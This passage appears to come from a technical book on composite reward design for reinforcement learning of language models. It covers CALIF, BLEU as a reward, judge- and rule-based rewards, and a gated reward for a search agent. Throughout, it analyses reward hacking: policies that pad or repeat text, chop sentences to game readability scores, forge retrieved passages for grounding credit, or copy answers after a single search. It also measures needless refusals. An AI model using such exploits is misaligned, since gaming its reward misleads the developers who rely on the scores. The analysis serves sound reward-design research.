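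2. The frozen copy computes the average log-probability per token of both answers, given the request alone. The two values become the lower and upper bounds.
3. During training, a rollout below the lower bound keeps its checker reward. A rollout between the bounds gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets any constraint.
4. A rollout above the upper bound gets 0.

The upper bound is necessary because text can become more probable by becoming repetitive. The table shows the results for the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters.

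| Reward | IFBench | Quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 |
| Checkers only | 41.4% | 2.16 |
| Checkers, much stronger drift penalty | 23.0% | 3.98 |
| Checkers and an unlimited bonus for probability | 36.8% | 1.91 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 |

With the unlimited bonus, average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, most of it repetition. The stronger drift penalty preserved quality only by preventing almost all learning. CALIF kept about a third of the gain in constraint compliance without lowering quality. It must also reject some good rollouts, since a response can be compliant, helpful and slightly more probable than the one sample that set the bound. But replacing the single samples with averages of eight changed little.

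The researchers also compared CALIF with judge rewards on two larger models. CALIF met more constraints in all four comparisons, but training with judge rewards led to higher quality ratings in three. Those ratings somewhat favour the judge rewards, because the evaluation used the same prompt. *STAIF* (2026) instead trains in separate stages, using preferences for requirements that code cannot check and checkers for the rest.

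### Word overlap with a reference

When a good example answer exists, code can count how much of its wording a response shares. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU, a measure from machine translation, computes p_n, the share of the response's n-word sequences (n-grams) that also occur in the reference. Repeats count only as often as the reference contains them. With the usual equal weights,

BLEU = BP · (p1 · p2 · p3 · p4)^(1/4)

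The brevity penalty BP is 1 if the response is longer than the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c that of the response. Without it, a response could score well with only a few words that are likely to appear in the reference. The ROUGE family of measures instead counts how much of the reference the response covers.

Suppose the reference is "The last confirmed sighting was in 2003".

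| Response | p1, p2, p3, p4 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The last confirmed sighting was in 2013 | 6/7, 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 | 0.81 |
| Nobody has seen one since 2003 | 1/6, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The first response has the wrong year and scores 0.81. The second is right and scores 0, or slightly more in versions of BLEU that smooth out zeros. People often object to BLEU as a measure of quality for this reason. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers used BLEU as a reward for training translation systems for years and ran into unstable training and worse output. Studies also found that n-gram measures agreed poorly with human judgement in translation, summarisation and code.

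Chang and colleagues nevertheless found that BLEU predicts people's preferences between chatbot answers quite well. They took 889 pairs of answers that users had compared and used strong models to write reference answers. With five references per prompt, users preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score in 74.2% of pairs. A reward model with 27 billion parameters picked the preferred answer in 75.6% or 77.6% of pairs (the paper gives both figures), and always choosing the longer answer was right in 65.1%.

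They then ran GRPO with BLEU as the only reward, on 5,000 prompts with one reference each. The figures below are averages over four benchmarks where a language model grades the answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
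| Imitating the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitating the references, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU works as a reward here, and computing it took as little as a forty-eighth of the time that an 8-billion-parameter reward model needed. But as the last row shows, imitating the same references for the same number of steps did better on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama. Although Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair, a developer who already has good references should try imitation first.

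### What made BLEU work

The choice of prompts mattered most. The researchers ranked prompts by the BLEU of the untrained model's answers and trained Qwen2.5-7B on sets of 1,000. The lowest-scoring prompts brought the benchmark average to 45.3, a random selection to 40.7, and the highest-scoring ones to 33.4, below the untrained model's average. A likely reason is that the untrained model often fails to follow the instruction on low-scoring prompts, which word overlap detects well. If the prompt asks for an answer in both Ukrainian and English, a response in one language misses half of the reference. Once every rollout follows the instruction, BLEU mostly measures how closely the wording matches the reference.

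Good references also helped, but stronger models did not always write more useful ones. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the worst result, 34.6, compared with 42.4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 45.3 for the dataset's original references. Length may explain this. Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512 during training. At that reference length, the brevity penalty cuts the score of even the longest permitted response by about a quarter, so training strongly encourages responses that run to the limit.

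In this experiment, the policy trained on BLEU made more accurate claims on two of three question sets than those trained by imitation or with the reward model, even though the example with the year suggests that BLEU should fail on factual questions. A wrong year lowers BLEU only slightly when everything else matches, but rollouts rarely differ in just one word. A policy that learns to produce the reference's names and numbers will score higher on average. BLEU's agreement with human judgments was lowest on mathematics and reasoning, where correct answers vary in form and one wrong symbol can make an answer wrong.

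Chang and colleagues also looked for signs that the policy was matching phrases at the expense of sense. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good as the reward model's in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases, counting ties. This is reassuring for a short run of 1,250 steps but doesn't rule out the problem in a longer one. Rewards that combined BLEU with ROUGE or with the reward model gave similar benchmark results.

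### Gaming a readability formula

A developer who wants plain writing might reward a low Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

grade = 0.39 · (words / sentences) + 11.8 · (syllables / words) − 15.59

Take this sentence, which has 20 words and 30 syllables:

> The committee postponed the vote because many members had not received the report, which the office had mailed on Monday.

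Its grade is 0.39 · 20 + 11.8 · 1.5 − 15.59 ≈ 9.9. Now put a full stop after every fifth word:

> The committee postponed the vote. Because many members had not. Received the report, which the. Office had mailed on Monday.

The words and syllables are the same, but there are now five words per sentence, and the grade drops to 4.1. The formula rates the text nearly six grades easier, even though it is harder to read. The grade would still be 4.1 if the words were in random order.

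The lowest possible grade is about −3.4, for a text made of one-word sentences with one syllable each, such as "Go. Go. Go.", so a policy that minimises the grade has an incentive to move towards such text. Rewarding a target range instead removes the incentive to go that far, but text chopped into short sentences can still score within the range. The code also introduces counting errors. A program that counts full stops as sentence endings will find two in "e.g.", and one that counts groups of vowels as syllables will find two in "mailed", which has one.

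The formula was a reasonable guide when writers weren't trying to score well on it. A reward function that uses it also needs components that detect broken sentences and lost meaning.

### Embedding similarity

Counting shared words misses paraphrases, so some designers compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

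In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) use cosine similarity to penalize models for stating an answer in place of reasoning. They trained the models on medical multiple-choice questions. Their code compares the reasoning with a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, the code multiplies it by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward.

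Comparing embeddings catches rewordings that a keyword search would miss, but it can't tell a shortcut from a conclusion. The list of phrases includes "We can conclude the answer is", which is a natural way to end a careful argument. All the reasoning also shares a single embedding, so a leaked answer may barely affect it when the text is long.

### Six components that guard one another

*Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models* (Deng and Ji, 2025) combines several of these measures to reduce prejudice about region, ethnicity and occupation in a Chinese context, although the training text is in English. Its fairness score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a response is neutral rather than discriminatory. A bland remark about the weather would easily satisfy this score, so five other components score the form of the response.

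| Component | What earns a high score | Bad response that also scores well | Component that should catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | the classifier predicts "neutral" | an empty or evasive answer | length, relevance |
| Relevance | an embedding close to the prompt's | a copy of the prompt | overlap |
| Overlap | few words in common with the prompt | an answer to some other question | relevance |
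| Length | near the target, with a natural ending | padding | fluency, repetition |
| Fluency | text that a small language model finds probable | one stock phrase repeated | repetition |
| Repetition | few repeated three-word sequences | random words | fluency |

Relevance and overlap make the clearest pair. Copying the prompt gives a relevance of 1, the maximum, but the overlap score is 1 − ρ², where ρ measures the shared vocabulary, so a copy gets 0 for that. The form score is

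form = 0.30 · relevance + 0.25 · length + 0.15 · fluency + 0.20 · overlap + 0.10 · repetition

The total reward is a weighted average of fairness and form. Form has twice the weight of fairness for the first 30% of training, and the two have equal weight for the middle 40%. For the last 30%, fairness has a weight of 1.4 and form has a weight of 0.8.

To see how strong the guards are, suppose an ordinary answer has a cosine of 0.6 with the prompt and a ρ of 0.3. The code converts the cosine to a relevance score with (cosine + 1)/2, so even an unrelated sentence, with a cosine of 0, gets 0.5. The last two columns show how much higher a fairness score each bad response needs to beat the ordinary answer, if the other components are equal.

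| Response | Relevance | Overlap | Weighted sum of the two | Fairness lead needed, early | Fairness lead needed, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.42 | | |
| Copy of the prompt | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The guards push the reward in the right direction, but only weakly by the end of training. If the classifier gives an honest answer about a sensitive subject a 95% probability of being neutral and a remark about the weather 99.5%, the remark about the weather gets the higher reward. Stretching the relevance score so that unrelated text gets 0, or using it as a gate, would make evasion much less rewarding. The code also multiplies each reward by random noise with a spread of about 5%. If it draws the noise separately for each response, a reward of 0.8 typically moves by 0.04, which is about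 the size of the copying penalty late in training.

During training, the Llama 3.1 model's fairness score rose from 0.74 to 0.93 and its relevance score from 0.81 to 0.84, while its fluency score fell from 0.88 to 0.87. The model improved on the score it was trained on without an obvious collapse in the other two, which fits the idea that the components restrain one another.

The results don't establish that the guards caused this, because Deng and Ji report no run with a component removed. They also don't show that the model became less prejudiced, because all three measures correspond to components of the reward, and the paper reports no human ratings or separate test of bias. The classifier was 99.7% accurate on validation data, but that data consisted of the same kind of machine-written examples as its training set. A policy can drift towards text that such a classifier misjudges with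 high confidence, as happened with Huang's fine-tuned judge in mathematics.

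## A search agent with five reward components

The de-biasing experiment measured success only with components of its own reward. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a policy trained on a composite reward and tested separately on held-out questions. The policy's accuracy on those questions fell while its training score rose.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and its task was to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. It wrote a query, a search program returned the most similar passages, and the policy then searched again or answered. Some question sets, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, consist mostly of questions about a single fact. Others, such as HotpotQA, have multi-hop questions, whose answers combine facts from two or more searches. The goal was to beat Search-R1, a published search agent with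 3 billion parameters.

Verma first rewarded only correctness, and the agent's performance levelled off around step 2,000, below Search-R1's. Partial credit made training more stable, but the policy still tended to answer from memory or ignore the passages it had found. Answering from memory can be as accurate as searching, but only for facts the policy has memorised. Verma therefore added four components that score how the policy searches.

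One of the project's largest gains came from changing the turn limit rather than the reward. The agent had been running out of turns on multi-hop questions, and raising the limit to four improved its accuracy on them by about 15 percentage points.

### Five scores from one transcript

| Component | Effect on reward | Computed from | Fault it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | adds | the answer and the reference | wrong answers |
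| Grounding | adds | the answer and the retrieved passages | guessing from memory |
| Cost | subtracts | the number of searches or turns | needless searches |
| Redundancy | subtracts | similar or identical queries | repeated searches |
| Action validity | subtracts | calls that the code can't parse | malformed calls |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, here for the words that the answer shares with the reference:

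F1 = 2 · shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "12 March 1998". The answer "The treaty came into force on 12 March 1998" has nine words and shares three with the reference, so its F1 is 6/12 = 0.5. The wrong answer "12 March 1988" shares two of its three words and scores higher, at 4/6 ≈ 0.67. The project's held-out measure was exact match, which gives no partial credit.

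The training framework, veRL, passed the reward function only the text of the policy's transcript and the reference answer, so Verma's code had to find the searches and passages in the transcript by looking for the tags around each call and result. The following code does the same with simplified tags and formulas. It treats only identical queries as repeats.

```python
import json
import re
from collections import Counter

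def blocks(text, tag):
    return re.findall(rf"<{tag}>(.*?)</{tag}>", text, flags=re.DOTALL)

def words(text):
    return re.findall(r"\w+", text.lower())

def overlap_f1(answer, reference):
    a, r = Counter(words(answer)), Counter(words(reference))
    shared = sum((a & r).values())
    return 2 * shared / (sum(a.values()) + sum(r.values())) if shared else 0.0

def profile(transcript, reference):
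    queries = []
    for call in blocks(transcript, "call"):
        try:
            queries.append(" ".join(words(json.loads(call)["query"])))
        except (ValueError, KeyError, TypeError, AttributeError,
                RecursionError):
            pass                          # counts as malformed below
    calls = transcript.count("<call>")    # includes unclosed calls
    passages = set(words(" ".join(blocks(transcript, "result"))))
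    answer = (blocks(transcript, "answer") or [""])[-1]
    target = words(answer)
    return {
        "f1": overlap_f1(answer, reference),
        "grounding": (sum(w in passages for w in target) / len(target)
                      if target else 0.0),
        "calls": calls,
        "repeats": len(queries) - len(set(queries)),
        "malformed": calls - len(queries),
    }
```

Any reward function that reads a transcript this way can't distinguish a passage that the search program returned from one that the policy made up and put between result tags. A policy could therefore forge a passage containing its answer and get the full grounding score without searching. The training program already has to record which tokens came from the policy, since it should update the policy only on those. A safer reward function would use the same record to ignore forged results.

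Grounding is also a weak test of whether an answer is correct. A passage about a treaty may give the dates on which countries signed it, ratified it and brought it into force. An answer with any of these dates is fully grounded, even if the question asked for a different one.

Malformed calls can also be handled outside the reward. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that letting an agent continue after an invalid call at test time, instead of ending the run as is usual, improved its accuracy.

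### How the plain sum failed

The first version added everything up:

R = F1 + wg · grounding − wc · cost − wr · redundancy − wa · malformed calls

At step 500, the training score was rising and held-out exact match averaged 26.8%. At step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50 and grounding about 88%, but exact match had dropped to 19.9%. Training collapsed around step 1,302, when responses grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

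According to Verma, the policy could earn the behaviour components without answering correctly, and they were easier to earn than F1, so it learned to look like a good researcher. Verma writes that the policy learned to "search a lot", but the log for step 1,000 shows about one query per question. That suggests a different failure, in which the policy searches once and copies an answer from the results. This earns the grounding reward, is efficient and can't repeat a query, but one search is too few for most multi-hop questions.

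The second collapse shows that the original length limit wasn't the only problem. The run could have had other faults, so the collapse doesn't prove Verma's conclusion that the structure of the reward was the cause. The drop of 6.9 points before the collapse may be partly due to chance if it was measured on the project's early test sets, which had about 36 questions each.

### The gate

Verma's repair multiplies the four behaviour components by a gate that depends on F1:

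R = F1 + F1 · sigmoid(F1) · (other terms)

Here sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and the other terms are the weighted grounding score minus the weighted penalties. The gate, F1 · sigmoid(F1), has these values:

| F1 | Gate | Reward if the other terms total 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.22 |

The next function computes both versions of the reward from the profile above, with weights chosen for illustration.

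```python
from math import exp

def reward(p, gated=True):
    other = (0.4 * p["grounding"] - 0.05 * p["calls"]
             - 0.1 * p["repeats"] - 0.2 * p["malformed"])
    gate = p["f1"] / (1 + exp(-p["f1"])) if gated else 1.0
    return p["f1"] + gate * other
```

| Rollout | F1 | Other terms | Plain sum | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right and grounded, two searches | 1 | +0.30 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
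| B: right from memory, no search | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C: wrong but grounded, one search | 0 | +0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| D: wrong and ungrounded, four calls with one repeat and one malformed | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

Both versions rank right answers above wrong ones. They differ most on questions that the policy can't yet answer. If a group contains only rollouts like C and D, the plain sum makes C more likely, and C resembles the behaviour logged at step 1,000. With the gate, C and D tie and the policy learns nothing from either.

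### Does the gate need to be smooth?

Verma argues that the gate should be smooth to keep the reward differentiable, and that a gate that jumps from 0 to 1 would make the reward discontinuous and the updates unstable.

This argument doesn't fit the training method. The reward affects the update only through the advantage, so training never differentiates the reward. F1 also isn't a smooth function of the text, since it jumps whenever a word changes. Verma also says the gate removes the gradient towards behaviour points on wrong answers. That is true in that C and D get equal rewards, but a hard gate would make them equal too.

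A better argument for the smooth gate is that it gives graded credit. Suppose the best answers in a group have an F1 of 0.5. A gate that opens only for an exact match would give the other reward terms no weight, while the smooth gate counts them at 31%, so a partly correct answer scores higher if it is grounded in its sources. The policy can then start learning to use its sources before it gets answers fully right.

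Graded credit also has a drawback, because F1 measures overlap with the reference answer, not correctness. In the treaty example, the gate is 0.44 for the wrong date but only 0.31 for the right date in a full sentence. Training can teach the policy to answer briefly, which raises the value for the right date but still leaves the wrong date with too much credit.

The sigmoid hardly matters. As F1 goes from 0 to 1, it rises only from 0.5 to 0.73, so the gate stays within 0.06 of 0.73 · F1. Multiplying the other terms by F1 alone and lowering their weights slightly would give nearly the same reward.

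### Penalties that vanish on wrong answers

The gate switches off penalties along with bonuses. Rollout D wastes four calls and scores the same as a rollout that answers wrongly after one careful search. The reward therefore gives the policy no incentive to avoid malformed calls or repetition on questions where it usually fails.

Penalties lower the reward for right answers by almost their full amount. If the other terms total −1.37, a perfect answer scores 0, the same as a useless one. The reward is sure to rise with F1 only while the other terms total more than about −1.08. With the weights in the code and a limit of four calls, the worst case is four malformed calls, which total −1.0, just above that bound. A designer who raises the turn limit should check that the worst case still stays above it.

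For agents that operate websites, Verma recommends a different arrangement in a later chapter. Penalties for invalid calls, unsafe actions and loops always apply, and only efficiency and similar extras depend on success. The search agent could use the same division:

R = F1 − 0.1 · repeats − 0.2 · malformed + gate · (0.4 · grounding − 0.05 · calls)

Rollout D would now score −0.3 and C would still score 0. The penalty for each search stays gated because applying it to failures would teach the policy to give up early on hard questions. This version still has a loophole, since a policy can avoid the penalties for malformed calls and repeated queries by never searching. None of the project's ablations tested it.

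If almost every answer has an F1 of 0, neither the smooth gate nor a hard one helps, because the gated rewards in a typical group are all 0 and produce no update. Verma acknowledges this and suggests starting with imitation training, giving more partial credit or using easier questions. The always-on penalties would still give some of those rollouts different rewards, but only based on how tidy they were.

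### Removing parts of the reward

Verma ran four ablations of the reward and training method. One removed Clip-Cov, which the project had adopted to stop the policy from narrowing its choices too fast. Clip-Cov excludes from the update the few tokens that most strongly combine high probability with high advantage.

| Version | Reported outcome |
|---|---|
| F1 alone | collapsed, with excessive searching; stopped around step 600 |
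| Plain sum, no gate | survived, but did worse and declined |
| Gated reward without Clip-Cov | survived, but accuracy zigzagged and multi-hop answers got worse |
| Constant in place of the gate | the worst of the four |

The ablation table gives only verdicts like these, without accuracies, so it is hard to tell how large the differences were. In the second row, the run with the plain sum didn't collapse, apparently because Clip-Cov was on. If so, the badly structured reward wasn't enough by itself to cause the original collapse. Verma concludes here that gating improves the result but isn't what prevents collapse. This narrower conclusion is easier to defend than the claim that the gate ended the hacking.

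The last row is odd. Multiplying the other terms by a constant gives a plain sum with different weights, as setting `gated=False` in the code shows. If the ablation did that, the second and fourth rows show different results for the same kind of reward. Verma argued that adjusting the weights only moves the hack elsewhere. Either the weights matter more than that argument allows, or two runs of the same design can differ this much by chance.

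The project's finding about tool-call spamming comes from the run on F1 alone. Without the behaviour components, the policy issued far more queries than the questions needed, many of them nearly identical, and accuracy did not improve. An extra search sometimes helps, and F1 does not penalize it. Verma credits the cost penalty with preventing the spamming. But the run removed all four behaviour components at once, and the penalty for repeated queries could also have prevented it.

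Removing one component at a time would answer that question, but those runs are unfinished. The run without grounding ran out of memory around step 618, but Verma still thinks it suggests that grounding is essential. The run without the cost penalty paused around step 250, and the one without the redundancy penalty had not started. The list of runs doesn't include one without the penalty for malformed calls. So the project doesn't establish that any of these four components is necessary.

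Verma also offers a reason why F1 alone collapses and the full reward doesn't. The full reward has several components, which push the policy in different directions and don't all stop giving a signal at the same time. This makes sense for questions that the policy has mastered. If every rollout in a group has an F1 of 1, F1 alone gives them all an advantage of zero, but the full reward can still favour two searches over four. The explanation doesn't account for progress on questions with an F1 of 0, where the gate is shut. Verma also tried four versions of the reward that normalise each component separately within the group, much as NVIDIA's GDPO does, but none did better than the gated sum.

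### The comparison with Search-R1

The main comparison uses exact match on six question sets.

| Question set | Verma's agent, 4B | Search-R1, 3B | Search-R1, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 61.1% | 58.7% | 63.8% |
| HotpotQA | 30.3% | 28.4% | 43.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.0% | 27.3% | 38.2% |
| Natural Questions | 33.3% | 40.6% | 48.0% |
| PopQA | 18.5% | 43.5% | 45.7% |
| MuSiQue | 0.0% | 4.9% | 19.6% |
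| Average | 28.2% | 33.9% | 43.1% |

The new agent leads the smaller Search-R1 on two sets by about 2 points each and trails it by 5.7 points on average. The two leads are too small to support Verma's claim that they result from the gated reward, because the comparison appears to come from the small early test sets. For instance, the scores of 61.1% and 33.3% match 22 and 12 correct answers out of 36.

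The gated reward may not have produced these scores. In an earlier chapter, before introducing the five-component reward, the book reports the same two figures, 61.1% on TriviaQA and 33.3% on Natural Questions, for a run that tested a better description of the search tool. If the table comes from that run, its scores don't measure the gate's effect.

The version that clearly combined the gate with Clip-Cov has two conflicting results. It scored 30.8% overall in one evaluation with 500 questions per set and 23.1% in another. The scores also differ on single sets, such as TriviaQA, where it got 55.6% and 44.0%. Verma lists possible causes, including differences in the questions, the tool description and the code for extracting the answer, but hasn't found which one is responsible. This version ranks first among the project's own variants in both evaluations. Both overall scores are below Search-R1's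 33.9%, though the tests may not be comparable.

Some of the shortfall probably has little to do with the reward. Search-R1 trained with about eight times as many examples per step. Verma traces much of the loss on Natural Questions to answers that contained the right evidence but not the exact wording, and the loss on PopQA to obscure facts that the search program failed to find. A reward for grounding can't help when the search doesn't return the right passage. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) found that better search engines consistently improved results and that strong ones also made training more stable.

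This single project is enough to show that a composite score can rise while the answers get worse. It is weaker evidence that changing the reward fixed the problem, because Verma also changed the controls on the update between the failed run and the best one, and the ablations that should separate these changes have no published accuracies. A fair test would train the same starting model several times with each of four rewards (the plain sum, a hard gate, a gate of F1 alone and the sigmoid version), keep Clip-Cov on throughout, and score every run on the same 500 questions per set.

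## Fitting weights to ranked examples: OpenAI's rule-based rewards

In the cases so far, designers chose the weights by judgement or by trying a few values. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI instead fitted the weights to examples. The researchers wrote down which kinds of response should rank above others, and a program found weights that reproduced the ranking.

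OpenAI wanted a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that sound similar, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Human ratings had been an awkward way to teach this. For requests about self-harm, some annotators preferred responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people elsewhere. Fixing such a fault can mean collecting the ratings again.

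DeepSeek uses "rule-based" for rewards computed by code, but in OpenAI's method a language model judges whether a response follows each rule. According to OpenAI's talk announcement, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule Based Rewards*, the company has used the method since the launch of GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

### From rules to a reward

1. The researchers decide which type of response each request needs. The options are a hard refusal (a short apology and a statement of inability), a soft refusal (a more sympathetic one, for someone at risk of self-harm) and compliance.
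2. They split the rules into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental".
3. A judge assesses each proposition separately. The component score is the probability that the judge gives to "yes".
4. Combinations of propositions define five classes of response, from ideal to disallowed. The probability of each class becomes a further component, so a hard refusal has 15 proposition scores and 5 class scores.
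5. A model writes four responses of deliberately different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a hard refusal, these are one ideal response, two flawed refusals and one response with the disallowed content. The rules determine their ranking.
6. A program fits one weight per component to these rankings.
7. During training, the weighted sum is added to the score from a reward model that learned only from human judgements of helpfulness.

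With φ1 to φN as the component scores, the total reward is

R = R_helpful + w1·φ1 + w2·φ2 + ... + wN·φN

The fitting program minimises the average, over all pairs of differently ranked responses to the same prompt, of

max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

This is called a hinge loss. A pair adds nothing to the loss if the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the other. If the gap is smaller, the loss grows with the shortfall.

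### An example with three propositions

Suppose a request calls for a hard refusal and three responses should be ranked A, B, C, but the helpfulness model's scores rank them C, B, A.

| Response | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed | Helpfulness | Total after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, polite refusal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B: refusal with a lecture | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C: the dangerous instructions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

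```python
import numpy as np

# Columns: refuses, judgmental, disallowed. Rows: A, B, C.
features = np.array([[1, 0, 0], [1, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1]])
helpful = np.array([0.0, 0.5, 2.0])
pairs = [(0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 2)]            # (better, worse)

w = np.zeros(3)
for _ in range(2000):
    total = helpful + features @ w
    for a, b in pairs:
        if 1 + total[b] - total[a] > 0:     # the lead is under 1 point
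            w += 0.01 * (features[a] - features[b]) / len(pairs)

print(w.round(1))                           # [ 2.  -1.5 -2. ]
```

The weight on "judgmental" is −1.5 because a penalty of 0.5 cancels B's higher helpfulness score and another 1 gives A the required lead. OpenAI's fit has more components and thousands of prompts but still takes only a few minutes on a laptop. About 300 prompts per response type were enough for a low error rate.

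The developer needs a ranking they trust, because the fitted weights will reflect any mistakes in it. Mu and colleagues had detailed policies to rank by, but they acknowledge that explicit rules are harder to write for a task such as producing a good essay.

Fitting also can't make up for a missing proposition. Suppose response D is a polite refusal that ends with a useless phone number, and the helpfulness model gives it 0.8. Its three proposition scores are the same as A's, so every set of weights leaves D ahead of A by 0.8. Someone has to notice the fault and add a proposition for it.

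The researchers could test a fitted reward before training by counting how often it ranked a flawed response above the ideal one. With the smallest judge, this error rate was 5.2% for hard refusals and 32.7% for compliance, compared with 0.3% and 1.5% with the largest. The smallest judge's low error rate on refusals is surprising because it classified only 43.8% of propositions correctly on average. One likely reason is that the fit uses probabilities, so a judge that answers "yes" to almost everything is still useful if it gives "yes" a slightly higher probability when that answer is correct. These error rates are probably too low, because the researchers had used their own judge to help filter the test responses.

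### Unsafe answers and needless refusals

The main experiment used PPO to train policies comparable in size to GPT-4. One baseline used only the helpfulness reward. Another added human safety data, for which experienced annotators rated four responses per prompt. Members of the research team then labelled responses to 353 prompts without knowing which policy had produced each one.

| Training | No unsafe content | No needless refusal | F1 |
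|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

F1 here combines the two percentages. The rule-based policy's lead of 1.3 points over the helpfulness baseline is only slightly larger than its standard error. The safety gain is clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. Llama Guard 2, an outside safety classifier, classified 85.7% of the baseline's responses as safe, compared with 95.2% of the rule-based policy's.

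The policy trained on human data reached 98.8% on those prompts. F1 weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally, so a developer who worries much more about unsafe answers could reasonably prefer the human data.

More careful data collection might also have improved that baseline. Its first version refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation, because only a third of the ranked examples for harmless requests included a refusal as a bad response. The researchers added more such refusals and retrained it, and the table shows the retrained version's results.

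The rule-based method needed human labels for only 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve the judge's instructions. When they limited the human-data baseline to the same number of responses, a medium-sized policy needlessly refused 28.5% of harmless requests under that baseline and 6.3% under the rule-based reward. Different people labelled the two sets, so the comparison is rough. The label count also leaves out the work of writing the propositions and repeatedly revising the judge's prompts.

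### Did fitting the weights help?

The researchers also tried hand-set weights on the five classes, from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for a disallowed one. The table shows these and other ablations on medium-sized policies. (The paper's appendix seems to have swapped the headings of the first two measures, so the labels here follow its discussion.)

| Version | No unsafe content | No needless refusal | Hard refusals in ideal style |
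|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set weights, times 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Fitted, no helpfulness score on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| Fitted, no prior imitation of ideal responses | 95.8% | 88.8% | 61.7% |
| Imitation, then helpfulness reward only | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |

Fitting changed the overall balance very little. F1 was 94.1% with fitted weights and 93.1% and 92.9% with the two hand-set versions, with standard errors of almost a point. Refusal style varied more. Multiplying the same hand-set weights by ten raised the share of ideal refusals from 2.9% to 67.5%. The size of the weights matters because the rule-based sum is added to a helpfulness score whose scale the designer didn't choose. The hinge loss includes that score, so fitting sets the size of the weights as well as their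 ratios. This may be fitting's main benefit when a composite reward includes a learned reward model.

In the last row, the policy first imitated ideal responses and then trained on helpfulness alone. Imitation had brought the share of ideally styled refusals to 56.2%, and the later training erased it.

These automatic measures use the same propositions as the reward, but with different prompts and without the fitted weights. A fault that the propositions don't cover would therefore go undetected in both the reward and the evaluation.

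### When a judge replaces code

A judge can score properties that nobody can express in code, such as whether a refusal sounds judgmental. But a policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors, as one did with Huang's fine-tuned judge. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) also describes judges' decisions as nearly deterministic for objective requirements such as length and format, but harder to trust for tone or helpfulness, where judges are most needed.

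Gupta and Joshi find in their survey that answer-matching rules usually err by rejecting good responses, as in mathematics, while judges that write out a verdict usually err by accepting bad ones, though they also list exceptions.

- Code accepts bad responses when it tests only a stand-in for the goal. A checker for logic puzzles compared only the predicted labels, so one trained model listed labels instead of finding the rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.
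- Program tests also mostly accept bad responses, except those written by a language model.
- A reward model called AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

The direction of error therefore depends on what the scorer checks and who built it. Using several judges helps less than expected because they make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which votes from nine leading models were equivalent to about two independent votes.

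A policy doesn't exploit every weakness in its reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with biases deliberately added to judges. Policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, but not the other two.

### Checklists that mix code and a judge

OpenAI's propositions apply to a whole type of request. Since 2025, many researchers have instead had a language model write a separate list of criteria for each prompt. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes such lists for 130,000 user requests. A large model is given responses of varying quality, then writes yes-or-no questions that cover their possible failings and rates the importance of each from 0 to 100.

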